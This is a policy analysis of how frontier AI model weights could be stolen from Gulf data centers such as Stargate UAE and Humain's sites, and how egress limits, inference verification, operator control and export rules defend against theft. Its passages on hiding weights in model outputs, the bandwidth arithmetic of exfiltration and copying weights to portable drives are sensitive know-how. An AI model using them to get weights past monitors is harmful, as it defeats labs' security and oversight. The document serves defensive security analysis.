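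If each user also received a one-megabyte image each day, the same 1 percent would be enough to steal the full file in about ten days. Voice and video would make it faster still. A site in Abu Dhabi that serves only text would be much easier to protect, and the operator could generate images and video with separate, less valuable models on a different network. Programming agents, which write far more than 10 pages a day, would need their own limit.

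A thief who controls the servers could try to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check against this. A model picks each word partly at random, using a number called a seed that the operator can record. A second, trusted server can then repeat the calculation with the same seed and check whether the model would have produced that answer. The match is never perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently, and a thief could hide some data in those small differences.

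In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, the check left less than 0.5 percent of the traffic usable for theft. At a site that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. One of the paper's authors works at Anthropic, so at least one lab is interested in the method.

In the Gulf, the trusted checking server would ideally be in the United States, out of the host state's reach. But the lab would then have to send customers' questions and answers there, which Saudi data rules may forbid and which would defeat the purpose of a "sovereign" AI service. Putting the server in Abu Dhabi avoids this problem, but the server would then need the same protection as the weights.

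*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests another design, in which a weaker "gateway" model writes the answers for the user and can only send the strongest model short questions. Very little data then has to leave the strongest model's network. A lab could put the gateway in Abu Dhabi and keep the strongest model's weights in the United States, though answers would be slower and probably somewhat worse.

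Training sites can have much stricter limits on outbound data, because a training run has no customers and hardly any data needs to leave until it ends. If the lab spreads the run across several Emirati sites, the links between them would have to be too fast for any useful limit. The lab would then have to treat the cables as part of the secured network and limit the data leaving the whole group of sites.

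An egress limit also has to cover every exit, so the management network and the building's control systems each need a limit or no outside connection at all. The limit should apply to the whole site as well as to each server, because weights can be stolen from many machines at once. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights, a theft that could be finished before anyone can react.

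The state-owned carrier can't raise the limit, because the operator's own equipment enforces it inside the building. But the carrier could help a thief by not reporting unusual traffic, so the operator should rely on its own measurements.

### Drives carried out by hand

None of these limits applies if somebody carries the weights out of the building on a drive. Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from their analysis. A fast portable drive can write a gigabyte per second, so copying a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes, and no network equipment records it.

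A thief carrying a drive out of an American site has to get past the guards and then avoid the police, while one working for the government in Abu Dhabi might only have to reach a car outside. The government also doesn't need to send the weights over subsea cables, since it can run the model on chips a few miles away, but a foreign intelligence service would still have to get them out of the country.

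Labs can disable the ports on their servers, search everyone who leaves and keep count of every drive on the site. But local guards may do the searching, and some drives have to come and go for legitimate reasons, such as to deliver a new model. It would be safest if nobody at the site could write unencrypted weights to a drive, but that depends on hardware protections that the first chips in Abu Dhabi may lack.

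## Theft by China or other states on the host's territory

China probably wants American model weights more than any Gulf government does, and it is one of the few countries that could mount an OC5 operation to get them. It doesn't govern Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, but its spies could steal weights from a data center there without the host's help. The host could also let Chinese specialists into the data center or give China weights it had already copied.

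A Chinese team working alone would have to rely on hacking, bribery and tampered parts, as it would at a data center in Texas, because it can't order a guard to open a door or threaten a technician's visa. With the host's help, China would have a much better chance of stealing the weights. The Emirati authorities could arrange repeated visits to running servers, and Chinese chip engineers could do the hardware work that an Emirati team might struggle with. The host would keep its own copy of anything it shared, but Beijing would know about the theft and could threaten to reveal it.

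### Gulf ties to China

The most detailed public account of Emirati ties to China is *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper draws on a visit to the UAE in late 2024 and interviews with officials and executives, some of whom the Emirati embassy had suggested. It is the source for most of the ties in this table.

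| Tie | Date | Evidence | Emirati position |
|---|---|---|---|
| $82 billion in non-oil trade with China | 2023 | Emirati government estimate | Openly values it |
| Joint air force exercise in Xinjiang, China | July 2024 | Not disputed | Part of a wider partnership |
| Suspected Chinese military site at a port near Abu Dhabi | 2021–23 | US intelligence, some of it leaked | Stopped the work in 2021 but denied that the site was military |
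| Huawei equipment in G42's data centers | Until about 2024 | G42; Microsoft staff saw its removal | Says it is gone |
| e& agreement with Huawei on networks and data centers | February 2024 | Companies' own announcement | Openly values it |
| G42's shares in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor | Until November 2023 | G42 and press reports | Says G42 sold them voluntarily |

Trade is weak evidence, since China is also the largest trading partner of Japan and Australia, both close American allies. The air exercise matters more because the UAE flies Western combat aircraft, and CSIS thinks the exercise may have let the Chinese military learn about their capabilities. The e& agreement is the most relevant to a data center. G42 may have removed its Huawei equipment, but e&, the state-owned carrier that would probably handle much of the campus's traffic, still works with Huawei.

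Emirati officials told CSIS that they were "decoupling" from China in AI, and one said this had to happen in "that isolated part of our economy". Another called a complete break with China "anathema". The two statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether the isolated part includes telecom networks and drones.

Saudi Arabia has similar ties to China, though less detail is public. China is also its largest trading partner, as Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief in May 2025, and the two countries' navies trained together in China in 2023. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) describes Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent as suppliers of data centers and telecom networks across the Gulf. Humain has pledged to divest from China, according to American Security Project's *The United States’ Precarious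 AI Strategy in the Middle East*, but nobody seems to have publicly checked whether it has done so.

### How far G42 has cut its ties

G42 has gone further than any other Gulf company in distancing itself from China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers (Confino 2023, *‘We cannot work with both sides’*). A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though another admitted that much of it had already lost a good deal of its value. A later press account valued the Huawei equipment at only $150 million. Both figures could be right, since the first covers all Chinese hardware and may use the original prices, but the first probably exaggerates how much G42 gave up.

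G42's sale of its Chinese shares is less convincing. The Wire China reported that a G42 fund had taken a $100 million stake in ByteDance, TikTok's owner, months before G42 said it had sold its Chinese shares. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that G42's Chinese holdings had moved to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company. Sheikh Tahnoun oversees both Lunate and G42. CSIS calls this more of a reorganization than a true divestment. It also finds it odd that China did not complain publicly about G42, because China has retaliated against other countries for removing its equipment. CSIS suggests there may have been a quiet understanding. That is possible, but China may have wanted to protect the rest of its business in the UAE.

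The transfer of the ByteDance shares matters mainly because it suggests that G42's owner did only what was needed to satisfy Washington. Owning shares in ByteDance doesn't give ByteDance access to a server in Abu Dhabi.

### What reportedly reached Chinese companies

The most serious allegation is that technology from G42 helped China improve its missiles. On October 25, 2025, the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had given technology to Huawei. According to *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, Middle East Eye's summary of the story, the technology included software that optimizes a missile's flight, and China used it to extend the range of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. It was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the software, and the UAE may not have broken any law.

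The story relies on anonymous sources, and no government has published the intelligence. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China Should Throw Sand in the* (2025) urges Washington to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE, but calls G42's involvement unconfirmed. American Security Project describes the goods as American semiconductors, while accounts closer to the Financial Times report describe software. If the story is right, technology went from G42 to a Chinese company and then to the Chinese military, and stolen weights could take the same path. But the alleged transfer happened before G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers, and it doesn't show that G42 took anything from an American partner.

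In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal described how the US government had tried to determine whether it could trust G42. US intelligence believed that Beijing was using its relationship with the company to gain access to American technology and AI research, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path To Advanced AI*. In 2023 the CIA sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to assess G42 and Sheikh Tahnoun.

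The fullest retelling in English is *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American*, from the Belarusian news site Nasha Niva. Xiao promised that Americans could visit G42's data centers and talk to its staff. When American intelligence found facts that contradicted his promises, Gannon unofficially told Xiao or the Emirati authorities, and the problems soon disappeared.

That could mean that G42 fixed the problems, or that it learned what the Americans could see and hid it better. Some officials in Washington remained unconvinced. Gannon has since left the CIA and now helps American businesses in the Emirates as a consultant, so his favorable view of the country deserves some caution, although nothing suggests that he misreported what he found.

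### American counterintelligence abroad

In the United States, the FBI can ask a judge for a wiretap or a search warrant, follow a suspect and make an arrest. Its agents at the American embassies in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh can't do any of this without the host's permission. If they suspected a technician at Stargate UAE of working for China, they would have to ask the Emirati authorities to investigate. Sheikh Tahnoun, the UAE's national security adviser, would then have an interest in both the investigation and the company it might embarrass.

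The CIA can recruit sources in the Gulf, but it can't compel a witness to talk or a carrier to hand over records. Even Gannon, a station chief with the personal backing of the CIA's director, got into G42's buildings by invitation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, also has too few people to do the work. It lost staff and $20 million of its budget in 2025, according to American Security Project. The department asked for $303 million for the bureau for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $171 million. The bureau's inspectors mostly check what happens to American goods, so even a much larger staff would detect smuggling more often than espionage.

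American intelligence agencies don't need a warrant to listen to foreign officials overseas, so they might learn of a deal between Abu Dhabi and Beijing from the officials' own calls. The 2022 intelligence about G42 suggests that they can find out about such transfers, but they apparently learned about that one after it had happened. If the host had given China a copy of a model's weights, finding out afterwards wouldn't get the copy back.

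Several researchers think theft would be easier in the Gulf. In late 2024 Yusuf Mahmood, then a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer, an AI news site, that securing weights at sites abroad would be "significantly harder". Konstantin Pilz of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, said China would find it "a lot easier" to steal models trained there, partly because the United States is less able to investigate and prevent theft. Just Security made a similar point about the Gulf in 2026.

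None of these researchers points to a theft from a Gulf data center or compares how often thefts succeed at home and abroad, and no public data would allow that comparison. They base their judgment on the legal and practical limits of American agencies. Those limits are real, but the evidence doesn't support a claim as strong as "a lot easier." The Salt Typhoon hackers got into US carriers even though the FBI had full legal authority there. CSIS researchers also toured a G42 data center used by Microsoft and found no reason to doubt the companies' claim that its security matched normal American commercial practice. However, they questioned whether that standard would stop a state attacker in either country.

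China's record in the region shows that it can operate there on its own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Middle Eastern telecommunications providers* (2023) lists a campaign in which the Chinese state group Gallium broke into telecom companies and stole login credentials. According to CyberScoop, the researchers who found the campaign had only medium confidence that Gallium was involved, because Chinese groups may share tools. Check Point's *China-Nexus Activity Against Qatar Observed Amid Expanding Regional Tensions* describes how at least two Chinese-linked groups targeted organizations in Qatar after the war with Iran began, using news of the conflict as bait. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Exploit Iran War to Target Maritime and Energy Companies* reports attacks on companies in the region and an attempt to spy on an AI and robotics company in South Korea. These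 operations were remote, so they did not depend on weak American counterintelligence in the Gulf.

That weakness would matter most for physical spying. Many Emirati data centers bar Chinese nationals, according to Georgia Adamson, a CSIS author who also spoke to The Cipher Brief. This rule keeps out the most obvious suspects, but a Chinese intelligence service could instead recruit an Indian technician or a British contractor, and would probably prefer to do so.

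### Renting computing instead of stealing models

A Chinese company that wants a better model can rent American chips in a Gulf data center over the internet and train its own, so it may not need to steal one. Egan considers remote rental more worrying than chip smuggling, which inspections and location tracking can largely control. The tenant could be a shell company registered in Singapore or Dubai, and in 2025 even US law did not require cloud providers to look closely at who was using their chips. Pilz adds that a Gulf company could train a model for a Chinese customer and send over the weights.

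Training a model can be cheap compared with espionage. DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model at about $5.6 million in chip rental, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. RAND assumes a budget of up to $10 million for a single OC4 operation, which might fail and could cause a diplomatic crisis. Training a leading model in 2026 costs far more, but the customer would still get a model it understood and could improve.

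Critics of American policy fear that G42's computing power could end up rented to Beijing, Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, an Italian article on the July 2026 decision to let the UAE buy unlimited chips. Export licenses had limited Chinese remote access to data centers in the UAE, but Just Security explains that those limits ended when the licenses were no longer required. There is no public evidence yet that a Chinese company has rented a large part of a new Gulf cluster.

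Renting chips would reduce China's need to steal weights, as distillation already does, but would not eliminate it. A stolen model can be used immediately and includes any advances the American lab has made that Chinese labs have not. Rented chips could also make theft more useful, because a Chinese customer could run the stolen model on them instead of on scarce chips at home. A customer who trains models also has a legitimate reason to download terabytes of data. An operator with such customers should therefore keep them on a separate network from the American lab's weights, with its own egress limit.

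### Iran and the war

The war has brought the UAE closer to Washington against Iran, but there is little sign that it has moved the UAE away from China. Just Security describes the UAE as a "close and vocal supporter" of the American side and suggests that its new access to chips was partly a reward, but reports that it made no visible concessions on its relationship with China or Russia in return. Before the war, a former senior US official told Middle East Eye that the UAE was unlikely to be loyal to the United States. Fighting a common enemy may have improved trust between the US and Emirati militaries, which could help investigators who need the UAE's cooperation, but it doesn't give the UAE a reason to stop trading with China, its largest partner.

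Iran is attacking the UAE online as well as from the air. In September 2026 Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, head of the UAE's Cyber Security Council, blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards for many of the cyber attacks, according to The National's *Iran's IRGC behind 'many' cyber attacks on UAE, says security chief* (2026). He told the radio station Dubai Eye 103.8 that the energy sector was the main target, followed by government and finance.

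Most of this activity seems meant to disrupt. A security company told The National (2026) that early in the war about 90 percent of the attacks Iran-aligned groups claimed on Telegram were attempts to overload websites. By April the groups were claiming more break-ins, which were harder to verify. Al Shouk (2026), in *UAE cybersecurity chief on methods Iran used to target nation during conflict*, reported in November on malware designed to erase systems. Such an attack could destroy logs and disable alarms at a data center, and a thief working for another state might take advantage of the confusion.

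The evidence that Iran has tried to get into data centers through their networks is thin:

- Official guidance from Abu Dhabi in May 2026 mentioned attempts to disrupt data centers in the Gulf, according to The Jerusalem Post, but did not describe any theft.
- The research group FearsOff says pro-Iranian hackers attacked Amazon's sites in Dubai and Bahrain in an operation called Olalampo, according to Security MEA's *Cyber Warfare Spills Across Gulf as FearsOff Documents 900+ Strikes*. But The Hacker News (2026) uses that name for an Iranian spying campaign that began a month before the war and targeted various organizations and people across the region. FearsOff may have confused two things.
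- Check Point Research saw a sharp rise in attempts to break into internet-connected cameras in the UAE, Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait from the first hours of the war. It thinks such attempts may warn of a coming strike.

The largest claimed theft is unconfirmed and comes from Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, which has every reason to exaggerate, as similar groups do. bne IntelliNews' *Iran-linked hackers claim major cyberattack on Dubai government infrastructure* (2026) reports that Handala said in April it had taken 149 terabytes of classified documents from three Dubai government bodies and destroyed far more. Moving 149 terabytes would take about 33 hours at 10 gigabits a second. If the claim were true, the hackers would have taken more than a hundred times the size of a frontier model from Dubai's government networks.

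There is no public evidence that Iran has tried to steal model weights. It could use a frontier model for hacking, but it can hurt the Gulf's AI industry more easily by frightening off investors. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) argues that Iran struck Amazon's sites for this purpose.

### Why Gulf services would keep other spies out

The UAE has strong reasons of its own to guard Stargate UAE. Emirati ministries are supposed to use the models there, so a Chinese or Iranian spy inside the data center could read the government's questions and documents. The UAE would also risk its supply of chips if anyone stole an American lab's weights from the site, even if it wasn't involved.

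The UAE is also well equipped to watch foreigners on its territory. In January 2010 a team widely believed to be Israeli assassinated a Hamas commander in a Dubai hotel. Within a month the police had traced the team's movements through hotel and airport cameras and published the suspects' photographs. But the killers had left the country before anyone found the body. A spy who took weights out on a drive might also leave before anyone discovered the theft.

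Emirati agencies warn about China as well as Iran. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Cyber Espionage Targeting Networks Worldwide* (2025) says Chinese state hackers have spied on telecom, government and military networks since at least 2021. American and allied agencies had published a very similar warning two days earlier, so the Emirati notice may reflect their findings rather than the UAE's own investigation. Even so, the UAE was willing to name its largest trading partner in public. The National (2026) also reports Al Kuwaiti's description of a 2025 zero-day attack that the UAE stopped before it did any damage. The alert came from a private partner, which suggests that an American operator's own monitoring may be as important as the host's.

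The UAE has strong reasons to expose an Iranian spy and ask for American help. Publicly arresting a Chinese spy at the campus, however, would damage relations with Beijing and make Washington doubt the site's security. The Emirati authorities might prefer to send the spy home without telling anyone, in which case the lab would never learn that it needed to check whether its weights had been copied.

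## What changes when a US company operates the site

Having a US company operate the site helps a great deal against some kinds of theft but hardly at all against others. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle will run the computers, so no Emirati administrator should ever need a password that gives access to the weights. But G42 is constructing the building, and the Emirati state still controls the police, courts and telecom carriers.

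### Who runs each layer

Announcements use the word "operate" loosely. *Microsoft, G42 Announce Major UAE Data Centre Expansion*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Khazna will build and operate 200 megawatts of new capacity for Microsoft, but in their own statement, carried in Zawya's *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE's digital future with major data centre expansion*, the companies say only that Khazna will deliver it. Khazna will presumably manage the power, cooling and building access while Microsoft runs its own servers. At Stargate UAE, G42 pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*.

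| Layer | Stargate UAE | Microsoft's UAE sites | Humain's sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Emirati; terms not public | Terms not public | Terms not public |
| Power | Emirati suppliers | Emirati suppliers | Humain arranges it |
| Building | G42 pays, Khazna builds | Khazna builds the new capacity and probably runs it | Humain, in some cases with xAI |
| Network | Cisco equipment inside, Emirati carriers outside | Microsoft inside, Emirati carriers outside | Humain, with the Saudi carrier's subsidiary center3 |
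| Servers | OpenAI and Oracle run them; owner unclear | Microsoft owns and runs them | Humain owns some; Amazon manages others |
| Cloud software | OpenAI and Oracle | Microsoft | Amazon in its own zone; unclear elsewhere |
| Model | OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, open models | xAI's Grok, Humain's ALLaM, whatever Amazon's customers run |

Some of the servers at Stargate UAE may belong to G42. *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a company release carried by AAP, describes a cluster that G42 is building "for OpenAI" and lists it among the projects that G42's own chip approval would speed up. If G42 leases the servers to OpenAI, the lease matters for security, because a company that leases out servers usually keeps some right to inspect them and to take them back when the lease ends.

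Humain has at least three kinds of arrangement with US companies. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership* (2025) describes plans to provide, deploy and manage up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh for training and inference, which is close to how Microsoft works in the UAE. Under a separate 500-megawatt agreement with AMD, Humain oversees the data centers, power and fiber while AMD supplies chips and software, so no American company is clearly in charge of the machines. In *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025), xAI says it will design, build and operate data centers jointly with Humain. Joint operation is the hardest to judge because staff from both companies may have administrator accounts.

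### Four chips in five

Under a preliminary deal from May 2025, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reports that 20 percent, or 100,000 chips a year, would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centers in the country.

The first approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department cleared the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors each for G42 and Humain, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). The split may also no longer apply, since Washington decided in July 2026 to let the UAE buy unlimited chips.

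Even a strict 80/20 split of chips between US companies and G42 would be little evidence that model weights are safe, because a single eight-chip server in G42's share could expose a whole model. American models may well run on those servers, since Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, expect US cloud companies to use G42's chips as well as their own. G42's share would also give the host state somewhere to run a model it had stolen, as a single year's 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 eight-chip servers.

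### What the operator controls

If G42 ran a site by itself, Sheikh Tahnoun could tell his own company to copy the files. The table compares that case with a US-operated site.

| Route | What a US operator changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the administrators to hand over weights | Their employer is outside the host's jurisdiction | Closed, if they work abroad |
| Hacking over the internet | The operator brings its own security team and software | Narrowed |
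| Recruiting an administrator | The operator decides who gets an account | Narrowed |
| Recruiting guards and building technicians | Many still work for local firms | Open |
| Secret visits to running servers | The operator may notice a machine go offline | Slightly narrowed |
| Seizing the site | The operator can withhold keys and updates | Narrowed |
| Tampering during construction | A G42 company still builds the halls | Open without American inspectors |
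| Tampering with deliveries and repairs | The operator can buy, escort and check its own parts | Narrowed |
| Watching traffic through the carrier | Nothing outside the building | Open, though encryption hides the content |
| Theft by another state | Better monitoring, but no American police | Narrowed online, open on the ground |

The first row shows the biggest gain. It also comes with some legal protection, because American law generally forbids US providers from giving the content of users' messages directly to a foreign government unless the two countries have a special agreement. A company that wants to refuse an Emirati demand for conversations can truthfully say that complying would break US law, but it can't use this rule to refuse a demand for model weights.

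An operator loses much of this gain if it gives powerful accounts to people who live in the country, because the state can put pressure on them no matter which company employs them. Microsoft said in late 2025 that it had almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, of 40 nationalities, including nearly 100 engineers. It didn't say how many of them could administer the AI servers.

OpenAI says in its security policy for foreign partnerships that no person or organization will get access to its models or systems without its direct approval. This should stop G42 from quietly adding an administrator, but someone could still attach a device to a circuit board.

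Patel and colleagues divide the defense of weights into four layers: cyber, hardware, physical and human. An American operator can control most of the first two by itself, but it shares control of the other two with its landlord and the local authorities. For the human layer, Patel and colleagues recommend background checks, training and continual contact with both American and Emirati intelligence. That makes sense against Chinese or Iranian spies, but it would also show the Emirati services much of how the operator looks for insiders. They also suggest that the UAE pay for American-led teams to attack the systems and report the flaws, which is safer, provided the reports go to the operator first.

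### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 keeps its American chips in its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of technical controls and rules that it says it developed under the guidance of the US and Emirati governments. G42 lists physical and electronic access controls, staff screening, continuous logging and the separation of regulated machines from others. It says the controls are in line with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures for US federal computer systems. This is a weaker claim than saying that the controls have passed an outside assessment.

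G42 plans to add a "Common Operating Picture", a continuous record of where each American chip is, who controls it and what it is doing. It also intends to use cryptography to track how much computing each cluster does and for what purpose.

These additions are mostly aimed at chip smuggling and unauthorized customers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in 2025 that preventing smuggling was easy because someone could visit a data center and count the racks. Counting racks can't show whether someone has copied the model weights. Patel and colleagues also warn that anyone with physical access can easily fake the location a chip reports.

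Usage tracking could help more. If G42 ran a stolen model on regulated chips, accurate records would show a lot of work that no approved customer had ordered. But G42 would keep those records, and the UAE's national security adviser controls G42. Staff screening has a similar weakness, since G42 can look for foreign agents and criminals but is unlikely to reject someone its own government sent.

It is unclear who audits the RTE. G42 mentions "auditability" and channels for talking to regulators, but names no outside auditor. The Commerce Department made its November 2025 approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements, so it presumably receives reports that the public doesn't see. The most prominent endorsement is from Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, who called the approach potentially "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard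 U.S.-made AI chips*. Helberg is not a neutral judge, because he has also led Pax Silica, the American partnership on AI supply chains that G42 says its plan supports.

Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42 requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity, physical security and the handling of technology. Microsoft says it enforces the terms with a compliance system based on "auditing standards", but doesn't name an auditor. It owns a $1.5 billion stake in G42 and has a seat on the board. That should let it see more than an outsider could, but it would also lose money if an audit went badly. An audit would be more credible if the auditors came from abroad, arrived unannounced and could read the original logs instead of G42's summaries.

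### Apple in China, Microsoft at the Pentagon

In February 2018 Apple handed Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by a provincial government, the operation of iCloud for customers in mainland China. A new Chinese law required companies to store such customer data in the country. Apple kept designing the software and said it still controlled the encryption keys.

The New York Times reported in 2021 that employees of Guizhou-Cloud, the state company, physically managed the servers and that the encryption keys were stored in the same data centers as the data. Apple had also given up the encryption technology it used elsewhere, because China would not allow it. New customer terms made Guizhou-Cloud the service provider, so the authorities could demand data from a Chinese company that American law didn't restrict. They therefore had little need to read the data secretly, and the Times found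 no proof that they had.

Apple lost control of access to iCloud in China but kept control of its technology. The same could happen in Abu Dhabi if G42 became the legal provider of ChatGPT to Emirati ministries while OpenAI continued to run the model. Labs should review customer contracts as carefully as building plans. Stargate UAE starts from a better position because its American operators can keep their encryption keys abroad. But Apple had sold iCloud in China for years before the rules changed, and by then it had too much business there to leave easily.

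A US company may rely on engineers abroad even to maintain sensitive systems in the United States. In July 2025 the investigative news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The department's rules allowed only American citizens and permanent residents to access sensitive data. To comply, Microsoft hired American "digital escorts" with security clearances to enter commands supplied by the engineers in China. Many escorts knew far less about the software than the engineers they supervised, and one told ProPublica that they couldn't reliably tell whether a command was malicious. Microsoft said it had followed the government's rules, but within days it stopped using China-based engineers for the Pentagon's systems. Nobody has publicly shown that any of these engineers misused their position.

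In that case the owner, the data centers and the customer were all American, but people in China could still influence what ran on the machines because they did the maintenance. A US company operating a site in Abu Dhabi may also have support engineers in other countries. The operator would need to specify who may issue commands and from which countries, and the person approving a command has to understand it.

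A Gulf site with remote administrators would reverse the roles, with the expert in the United States and the less skilled helper beside the machine. This is better for software, since the expert can check every command, but the expert can't see what the helper physically does to the hardware.

### What companies put there

The operator also decides what there is to steal.

| What the operator places on site | What a thief could take | Example in the Gulf |
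|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Partly trained and final weights, training code, some know-how | Amazon offers capacity for it; no leading lab has announced a frontier run |
| The newest models | A model ahead of most competitors | None confirmed |
| Older models | A model that others may soon match | OpenAI's service on chips in the UAE |
| Customers' stored data only | Conversations and documents, but no weights | OpenAI's UAE storage option, announced in 2025 |

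In August 2026 OpenAI began letting eligible organizations run ChatGPT on chips inside the UAE, an option it otherwise offered only in the United States and Europe. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reports that GPT-5.2 was the only model available there at first, although the newer GPT-5.6 family was already out. OpenAI's help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* later listed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and now includes the whole GPT-5.6 family.

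This means the weights of fairly recent OpenAI models are now in the UAE. OpenAI doesn't name the data center. The first phase of Stargate UAE was still unfinished in October, so the service probably started in a cloud company's existing data center.

GPT-5.6 is no longer OpenAI's newest generation, which makes a stolen copy less valuable, but the UAE service's lag behind the newest models has shortened quickly. OpenAI no longer lists image generation among the features the UAE service lacks. If the images come from the same servers as the text, a low egress limit will be harder to set. Workspace agents are still unavailable. OpenAI hasn't said whether it withholds features for security or lacks the chips to offer them.

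OpenAI says that logins, request routing and analytics may still take place outside the UAE. Customers who want everything kept in the country may dislike this, but it helps security because the host state then has no local login system to take over.

In its security policy, OpenAI acknowledges that some advanced models may carry risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments" and promises to evaluate the risks before each new deployment. Withholding such models could be the policy's strongest protection, since nobody can steal weights from a site that never received them. However, the policy gives no criteria for these evaluations, and OpenAI has not said publicly whether any model has failed one for the UAE.

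Microsoft said in late 2025 that it was using its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself. Taken literally, that puts Anthropic's weights in the country too, but Microsoft didn't name the models and may have been describing a service that sends some requests abroad. xAI has promised to deploy Grok across Saudi Arabia, for "every public and private entity", without specifying where the weights would be.

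A model adapted for one country is about as valuable to a thief as the original. According to Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to a local market by training a finished model further, for example in local dialects, because training a new one would cost too much. The adapted model keeps nearly everything the original learned. If G42's engineers help with the adaptation, OpenAI could let them supply examples and test the results without giving them the model's weights.

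The companies' statements are least specific about training. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes uses in government, energy, health care, education and transportation, and doesn't mention training models there. But the chips that serve those uses can also train models. Once a gigawatt of capacity is running in Abu Dhabi, a lab that is short of computing power in the US will be tempted to use it for research or training when demand is low, and people outside the company might not know.

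A lab could instead commit to waiting a fixed period, such as six months, after releasing a model before installing it in the Gulf, and could rule out training there. Emirati ministries would then always have weaker models than companies in Texas. OpenAI might find that hard to explain to the partner that paid for the data center.

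## Security agreements and export rules

The US government doesn't currently enforce any rule about which model weights an American company may send to Abu Dhabi. The Biden administration wrote one in January 2025, and the Trump administration dropped it four months later, before companies had to comply. The remaining agreements and licenses mostly concern chips and are mainly meant to keep them away from China.

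| Commitment | Text public? | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurances behind Microsoft's investment in G42, April 2024 | No | Mainly Microsoft | Apparently in force |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Yes | Commerce Department | Not enforced |
| US–UAE AI framework, May 2025 | Mostly through official summaries | The two governments | In force |
| Chip licenses for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | No | Commerce Department | Humain's conditions still apply; G42's have probably lapsed |
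| UAE export rule, July 2026 | Yes | Commerce Department | In force, with a deadline for G42 in April 2027 |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Yes | Nobody so far | Not binding |

### The assurances of 2024

When Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, the two companies gave binding assurances to the American and Emirati governments. None of the parties published them. Michael McCaul, who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that even Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing.

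Most of what is known about Microsoft's agreement with G42 comes from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who described some of the terms to Reuters in May 2024. G42 agreed to check who its customers were and not to let Chinese companies train models with Microsoft's technology. If G42 broke the terms, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, so it wouldn't have to go to an Emirati court to sue a company controlled by the UAE president's brother.

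Smith also said a later phase might involve sending model weights to the UAE. Microsoft couldn't yet keep weights encrypted while a model was running, so it was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data center with tighter limits on who could enter. Microsoft doesn't seem to have said whether it built one. Arbitration in London would be little help after a theft. Microsoft would have to notice the theft and accuse a partner on whose board it has a seat, and the arbitrators could award damages but couldn't get a copied file back.

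The US government had more direct influence through chip licenses. CSIS describes the Biden administration's approach as offering American computing power with conditions. In December 2024, Axios reported that a license for chips at a Microsoft-run site in the UAE required Microsoft to keep out people from countries under a US arms embargo and anyone working for a Chinese organization. This made theft slightly harder for China but did not restrict Emirati staff.

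### The only rule on weights

The Biden administration published its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) notes that the framework contained the first export controls on model weights. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) gives their entry in the control list as 4E091. The controls covered the weights of closed models (those not released for download) trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

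A company needed a license to send such weights to most of the world. Companies based in the United States and 18 close allies could still store and use their weights in many other countries if they followed security standards. The UAE wasn't one of the 18 allies, so the standards would have applied to an American lab's weights in Abu Dhabi.

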